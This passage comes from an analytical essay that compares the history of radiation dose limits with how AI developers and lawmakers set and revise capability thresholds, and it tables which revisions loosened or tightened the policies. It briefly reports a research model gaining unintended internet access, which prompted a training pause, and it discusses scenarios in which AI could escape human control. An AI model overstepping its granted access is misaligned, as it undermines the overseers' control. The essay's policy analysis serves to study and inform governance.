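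Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both research thresholds with a single one: a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic had previously used this as its working definition of AI R&D-5. The new version dropped the lower threshold, which Anthropic was struggling to rule out, and the commitment to make a full safety case at that threshold. Although the change took the form of a redefinition, it clearly loosened the policy.

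Anthropic also dropped its commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards, which had implied that it would pause if necessary. It now separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and moved protection against theft by states into the recommendations. Its main reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It still promised to delay development in some cases, for example if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model.

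Another reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could be very expensive. Williams and Freund accepted much of this reasoning. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed its new Risk Reports, which cover some models used only internally. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

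The argument from competition is sound but limited, because every company can make it and each relaxation strengthens the case for the next. Williams and Freund therefore argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Anthropic's first Risk Report claimed that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

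### Later versions and a threshold met by forecast

Version 3.3, in May 2026, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The February wording covered models that could significantly help a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model must replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier, so that a well-funded team would no longer need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. But the weapon need only be as destructive as COVID-19. The change lowered the amount of harm required and probably raised the amount of help required, so it is best classed as a redefinition.

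Anthropic revised the research threshold twice more. In April it specified that it meant the pace of improvement in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the threshold is reached if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

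A doubling means two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, twice the pace gives:

9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in a year.

The July revision narrows the threshold by excluding cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. The exclusion fits Anthropic's aim of detecting progress that feeds on itself, which it acknowledged had "proven difficult to operationalize".

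Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that it had not met the threshold, though with less confidence than before, SiliconANGLE reported. Its best task-based tests were no longer useful because models scored close to the maximum, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. The same post notes that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. A well-chosen threshold does little good if the safeguards it triggers have gaps like this.

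After reviewing a private version of the August report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In the example above, that would mean about 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference too small to measure reliably. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew the opposite conclusion from METR's evidence.

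In documents for its planned initial public offering, Anthropic warned investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and announced on 10 November that it had. It based the announcement on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. As Zinner argues, a forecast is useful here because measurements of progress arrive late. Anthropic had admitted in its filing that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards.

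Meeting the threshold required measures such as ambitious security research, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, and better testing of safeguards, but not a halt. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company had already met one goal in October by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

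On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company was voluntarily doing part of what it had stopped promising to do in February. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued for slowing down and for legal "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, but still thought that halting development was neither feasible nor desirable.

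### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded models from Low to Critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The company would release a model only if its grade with safeguards in place was Medium or below.

In April 2025 OpenAI kept only the High and Critical levels and allowed the release of High models with sufficient safeguards. It stopped tracking persuasion, planning to handle it through other policies. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it said so publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had also cut back its tests of fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose, without listing this among its changes.

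OpenAI also took a precautionary approach in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyberattacks if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI had to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In late 2026 it gave this rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off and no active defenders on the network, and a setup error gave them extra access, but it considered the result consistent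 with the Critical rating.

OpenAI made its procedures stricter in 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a new requirement for safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. OpenAI also introduced one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Earlier in the autumn, it had paused training of its most capable models for eleven days because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

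Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from May 2024 and calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the February 2025 version, the company added recommended levels of security but warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. The two companies had access to much the same published research, so they probably judged differently which harms count as severe.

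Anthropic has similarly left cyberattacks out of its formal thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds this odd, though he understands the argument that such attacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's 2024 AI Act set a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, which was meant to capture the most advanced models of the time. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents, though it can argue that its model should not be regulated this way.

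California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. This figure comes from a 2023 order by President Joe Biden, which set it above the training compute of any model then known. The strictest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill with the same compute figure, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

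Better algorithms have made that objection stronger. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter (a number the model uses in its calculations) and each token, or fragment of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

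DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, yet V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations three years later using one twenty-seventh as many, or about 4 × 10²³.

A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes looser over time for any given ability. But developers also use more compute every year, so more models exceed it, including some that may be fairly harmless by current standards. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using compute only as a first filter, to decide which models need closer examination.

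The European Commission can change the figure in the EU law as algorithms and hardware improve, and a Californian agency must recommend updates to the state's law every year from 2027. Neither figure appears to have changed so far. Lowering them would cover small but capable models, but it would also subject many more developers to the laws.

### Which revisions were stricter and which looser

The table classifies the main changes to company policies. "Judgement" means the company changed its view of a danger without citing a particular new finding.

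| Date | Revision | Type | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic drops the sixfold buffer | looser | difficulty of measurement |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic doubles the testing interval | looser | difficulty of measurement, cost |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic requires only more tests for self-copying models | looser | judgement |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic adds an AI research threshold | stricter | judgement |
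| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind links its safeguards to those of rivals | looser | competition |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for state weapons programmes | stricter | judgement |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | looser | judgement |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI allows changes in response to rivals | looser | competition |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders | looser | judgement, probably cost |
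| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a manipulation threshold | stricter | judgement |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic removes the lower AI research threshold | looser | difficulty of measurement, probably cost |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic drops the implied promise to pause | looser | competition, cost |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the novel weapons threshold | redefinition | judgement |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows the AI research threshold | redefinition, somewhat looser | difficulty of measurement |
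| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI requires safety cases and staged reviews | stricter | new evidence, from incidents |

Nine of the fifteen changes made a policy looser, and only one clearly followed new evidence of danger. The count is crude, since dropping a promise to pause matters much more than changing a testing interval. It also covers what companies promised, not how well they protected their models, and the two moved in different directions. Anthropic's safeguards became much stronger in May 2025, and version 3.0 of its policy did not lower any existing safeguards, but it weakened the commitment to add more.

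Outsiders have few ways to check whether a revision was justified, because the companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what to publish. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic in 2026, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

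## What the radiation record implies for AI thresholds

AI companies have so far loosened their thresholds more often than they have tightened them, whereas most radiation limits fell. If radiation is a fair guide to AI, this is a bad sign. The argument from one to the other has four steps:

1. Competent bodies set radiation limits on the evidence they had.
2. That evidence could not reveal harm that was slow, rare or unfamiliar.
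3. AI thresholds rest on evidence with similar gaps.
4. AI thresholds will therefore probably prove too lax and need tightening.

### How well the steps hold up

Most of the radiation committees were competent, although nobody knows what evidence the 1946 standard for shoe-fitting machines was based on. AI companies also employ capable people but explain their choices poorly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not explained how it defined its thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind 4% on setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company refers to "severe harm" without defining it. The 1941 radium committee also left its reasoning out of its handbook, but anyone could compare its limit with measurements of 27 people.

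Delayed or unfamiliar harm explains the cuts of 1990 and 2011 well, but not the cut of 1985, when the ICRP decided that the public should bear less risk. Although expert bodies later lowered five of the seven limits compared earlier, this doesn't mean AI thresholds have a five-in-seven chance of being too lax. The same few committees set most of those limits, often from the same studies, and people write about radiation limits partly because they fell. A limit that is too high is also easier to detect than one that is too low, because it can lead to injuries.

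The last step combines a prediction with advice. Thresholds that need tightening may stay as they are, especially if the people who set them would lose money by tightening them. Some thresholds may also be too strict, and Anthropic could have been right in 2024 to ask only for more tests of models that can copy themselves. It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that experts are more likely to underestimate than overestimate a harm nobody has yet seen.

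### What carries over

AI companies mostly test whether their models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act without human control. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held a workshop on thresholds at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Their account of it, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports a warning about groupthink in choosing which risks to test for. A model that passes these tests could still be dangerous in some other way. The 1941 radium limit protected people from a cancer the committee hardly knew about, but only because that cancer happened to require an intake similar to that for the harms it already knew about.

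Weak elicitation can miss a model's capabilities, much as a badly placed instrument can miss radiation. Frederick Flinn found no radium in five dial painters after holding his electroscope too far from them. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of finding security flaws. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 40% of such tasks and tests a model that solves 10% when working alone. The model appears far below the threshold, but a team of copies might solve 43%.

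Nobody can directly measure the quantities the ICRP uses to set its dose limits. *Radiation protection at CERN* (2013) explains that specialists instead measure substitutes designed to give a cautious estimate, so a dosimeter badge will usually overstate the dose. Tests of AI err towards understating a model's capability, because a result shows only the minimum it can do.

Risk also grows with the number of people involved. Committees lowered radiation limits partly because they expected many more people to be exposed, but a capability threshold stays the same whether a thousand people use a model or a billion. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly criticizes existing thresholds for barely addressing who may obtain a dangerous capability.

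Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build the number of users into a formula. They multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success does. With 1,000 attempts, a 1% success rate and $10 million of damage per success, the expected harm is:

1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million = $100 million a year.

If a model doubles both the attempts and the success rate, the harm rises to $400 million, $300 million of which the model added. They then scale the added harm by how the company releases the model, giving vetted access a lower weight than public access, while publishing the weights can increase the harm further. The structure is sensible, but their values for cyberattacks are their own guesses, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

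Conflicts of interest are worse in AI than they were in radiation protection. Manufacturers of X-ray equipment elected two members of the first American committee, whereas AI companies write their own thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they disagreed most with the idea that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process had the second-highest average (1.54).

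### Where the comparison breaks down

Under the linear model, halving a worker's radiation dose roughly halves the added cancer risk. Nobody has measured how risk changes with AI capability, and it could change much more steeply. One test that Anterola and colleagues draw on simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, in which every step has to succeed. The table shows how the chance of finishing depends on a model's reliability at each step.

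| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

A fairly small gain in reliability makes success about twenty times as likely. The risk of bone cancer from radium also rose steeply with dose, which made protection easier, because a limit set a little further below the dangerous level removed most of the risk. But AI capabilities are rising, so a steep curve means a model can go from nearly harmless to dangerous with little warning.

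A dose limit also caps exposure, whereas an AI threshold usually tells a company when to add safeguards. The closest counterpart in radiation protection is probably the dose at which an American employer must train a worker or issue a radiation badge. A threshold that is too high may do no harm if the company adds good safeguards early, but even a perfectly chosen threshold won't help if the safeguards don't work. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues tended to agree that nobody yet knows which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability.

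The most serious difference between radiation and AI is in how experts can learn from mistakes. Radiation limits improved because researchers could study injured radiologists, dial painters and bomb survivors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) argues that the hardest failures of AI control are likely to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover. If so, nobody could revise the threshold afterwards. This is a reason to be more careful with AI than the radiation committees were with radiation, and it means that regulators cannot rely on the committees' method of gradual correction.

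The objection does not apply to every danger. Researchers can count the victims of cyberattacks, if imperfectly. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, while Anterola and colleagues use a worldwide estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A threshold based only on reported losses would badly understate the problem.

Setting thresholds is easier for AI in one respect, because a company can test a model before releasing it and again a few weeks later, whereas a cancer caused by radiation may take forty years to appear. In March 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks, and that a later version might reach the full threshold within months. The closest parallel is the wartime plutonium limit, which the Manhattan Project cut within about a year because of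 animal experiments, before any worker fell ill. But tests of a model measure its capabilities, not the effects of its use. Slow harms, such as people losing the skill to check an AI system's work, would still take years to show.

### What researchers have borrowed from nuclear safety

Researchers who apply lessons from the nuclear industry to AI have mostly drawn on reactor safety rather than the history of dose limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, describes the interest in nuclear safety rules as fairly new. It includes researcher Akash Wasil's proposal that developers should have to show that their risks are below a level set in advance.

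In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries. American regulators want the chance of damage to a reactor's core kept below 1 in 10,000 a year, and French regulators use 1 in 100,000. In all four industries, governments decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they meet the standard. AI companies do both themselves, which Behrens and Özcan call an inversion of good practice. Their account of company policies dates from October 2024. New laws have since added some duties, but companies still choose their own capability thresholds.

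They also found that many industries adopted thresholds only after a disaster. The United States passed its law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed. Similarly, X-rays had been injuring people for about thirty years before anyone proposed a numerical limit.

At the Paris workshop, some participants doubted that AI could follow the nuclear example, because AI systems are new, keep changing and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Novelty need not prevent anyone from setting a limit, but the first limit for plutonium, then a new substance, was at least five times too high by the Manhattan Project's own later judgement. Reactor risks have been hard to estimate too. At least five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one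 per 4,000 reactor-years. Most of them were not subject to the American target, but the figure suggests that even engineers with good data on pumps and valves can be too optimistic.

In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in which companies would first decide what likelihood and severity of harm they could accept, then use that to help choose capability thresholds. For now, companies would base most decisions on the capability thresholds. This seems the best use of the nuclear example, because it makes companies state how much risk they accept without pretending they can measure it. The experts surveyed were similarly cautious, giving mild support to basing AI risk thresholds on those of other industries (0.61) but agreeing slightly more strongly that such thresholds may not suit AI (0.82).

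### Remedies modelled on radiation protection

ALARA is probably the most useful idea to borrow, because it protected workers when the limit was wrong. In 1977 the average worker received a tenth of the limit, so even after the risk estimate quadrupled, that worker's yearly risk was below the level the ICRP thought it had accepted at the limit. Risk from AI doesn't start at a threshold either. A model just short of the weapons threshold may still help some attackers, so a company that waits for the threshold before reducing the risk leaves them an opportunity.

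The British version, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), requires companies to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The surveyed experts supported ALARP for risks that are neither negligible nor unacceptable (0.90). *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the rule to complex models in safety-critical work, where an engineer can compare a model with other ways of doing the same job.

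The calculation is much harder for a general-purpose model that might cause a catastrophe. The NRC's figures imply spending about $10 million to prevent one death. If a safeguard lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it saves an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive:

8 billion × 0.000001 × $10 million = $80 billion.

A safeguard that lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by only one in a billion would be worth $80 million under this rule. Nobody can tell a reduction that small from a larger one, so the rule could justify almost any budget. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which recommends methods from safety engineering for AI, acknowledges that in a standard assessment even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity look infinite. It would still help if companies followed a more modest rule and adopted every cheap and effective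 safeguard without waiting for a threshold. Dial painters avoided most of their exposure this way when they stopped pointing brushes with their lips, more than a decade before there was a limit.

Wide margins are harder to transfer to AI. Newman and colleagues recommend them, and the radium limit lasted because it had one. That margin shrank only when researchers found harm at lower burdens, but if effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold margin for AI would last about ten months. Anthropic also found that it could not reliably measure the sixfold buffer it had promised. A margin for AI probably has to be set as a length of time, long enough to prepare the next safeguards before a model needs them.

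The ICRP's rule of justification permits an exposure only if it does enough good to be worth any risk at all. It would have ruled out shoe-fitting fluoroscopes, whereas the 1946 standard let shops keep using them within an exposure limit. The rule is too blunt to apply to a whole AI model, because a model that helps millions of people with ordinary work will nearly always pass. It works better for particular decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights or let anonymous users ask detailed questions about dangerous viruses. Few people would lose much if a company refused to answer such questions from anonymous users.

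Companies often ask instead how much risk a new model adds to what already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they measure this "marginal risk" against inconsistent baselines. If a company compares each release only with the one before, and each adds 10% to the risk, ten releases raise the total to 2.6 times its original level, though no single increase looks large. A fixed baseline would show the cumulative increase.

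Scheduled review would have helped with the exposure limit for the lens of the eye, where specialists relied mainly on a 1957 study for several decades. AI companies already revise their policies often, so a schedule alone would change little. The problem is that a company can loosen a threshold without new evidence that the danger is smaller. Reviewers could require such evidence, and they could also look for harms missing from the list, as participants at the Paris workshop advised.

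Many critics would go further and take the decision away from the companies. The International Center for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* calls for governments to agree on international thresholds. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) relies on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that in a democracy, experts only estimate a risk, and society decides whether to accept it. He suggested an upper bound for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, the same rate the ICRP used in 1977 as the ceiling for a safe industry.

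Khlaaf and Myers West are right that AI companies are deciding how much risk other people must bear. But they overstate how democratic earlier decisions were when they write that broad democratic deliberation largely produced American safety thresholds. For decades the government took its radiation limits from two private committees of experts. Those committees had much less to gain from a lax limit than an AI company has, and they still underestimated the risks of cancer and cataracts. An independent body setting AI thresholds would remove one source of error, but it would still need evidence, most of which the companies hold. The surveyed experts opposed leaving thresholds to governments alone (−0.42) and preferred panels that include companies, academics and the people affected (1.08).

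### The consensus condition in the Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the text given in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026), the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

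The Statement does not define "safely", and its supporters interpret the word differently. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, another signatory, Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compares the condition to drug approval, in which independent experts weigh benefits against harms.

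We can infer from the radiation record that consensus gives weak protection. Specialists broadly agreed on a tolerable X-ray dose in 1934, and the ICRP was confident of its risk estimate in 1977, but both understated the risk of cancer. Suppose scientists agree that a superintelligence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and they are wrong by a factor of ten, as the ICRP was in 1966. The expected death toll is then 8 million instead of 800,000. Public approval would be no better a safeguard, since the public bought some 400,000 bottles of radium water.

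This inference is a reason to ask for more than consensus, not to drop the ban. The Statement's wording allows this, because "not lifted before" makes consensus necessary without making it sufficient. A government could also require the experts to be independent, to use methods with different weaknesses, and to show that their tests would have detected the dangers they rule out.

One could also infer the opposite, that provisional limits worked. Doctors kept using X-rays under limits that were too high, patients benefited, and the records of successive generations of British radiologists suggest that the work became safer. If governments had banned X-rays until scientists agreed about the effects of low doses, the ban would still be in force, because they still disagree. Agreement on whether the risk is tolerable would be easier to reach, since specialists who disagree about the linear model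 can still agree that a chest X-ray is worth having.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, makes a related objection in a debate with Tegmark reproduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He argues that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe, so a ban would either prevent that research or give one approved group a monopoly on it. The plutonium experiments offer some support for his view that contained tests can correct a mistake in time. But those tests were informative because an animal given plutonium could not harm anyone outside the laboratory, whereas a superintelligence might.

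Provisional limits make sense only if people can survive the mistakes and correct them. Errors about radiation injured a few people at a time, so others could count the cases and lower the limit. Provisional limits are therefore reasonable for most present uses of AI, whose failures are limited, but much less reasonable for a system that could permanently take control from humans. How much this matters depends on how likely such an outcome is. Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01% in the debate, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot, while Scher and colleagues report that many experts think the chance of extinction is around 10%. These estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and the history of radiation limits can't show which is closer to the truth.

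Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe how a ban on superintelligence might work. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². They chose low figures because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a figure that is too high could be disastrous. The coalition enforcing the ban could revise the figures later, so the proposal combines a ban on superintelligence with a provisional limit on everything else. That limit would be a heavy restriction, since DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 took about three times the permitted amount. Better algorithms would also let developers do more with the same computing, so the coalition would have to restrict some research or keep lowering the limit.
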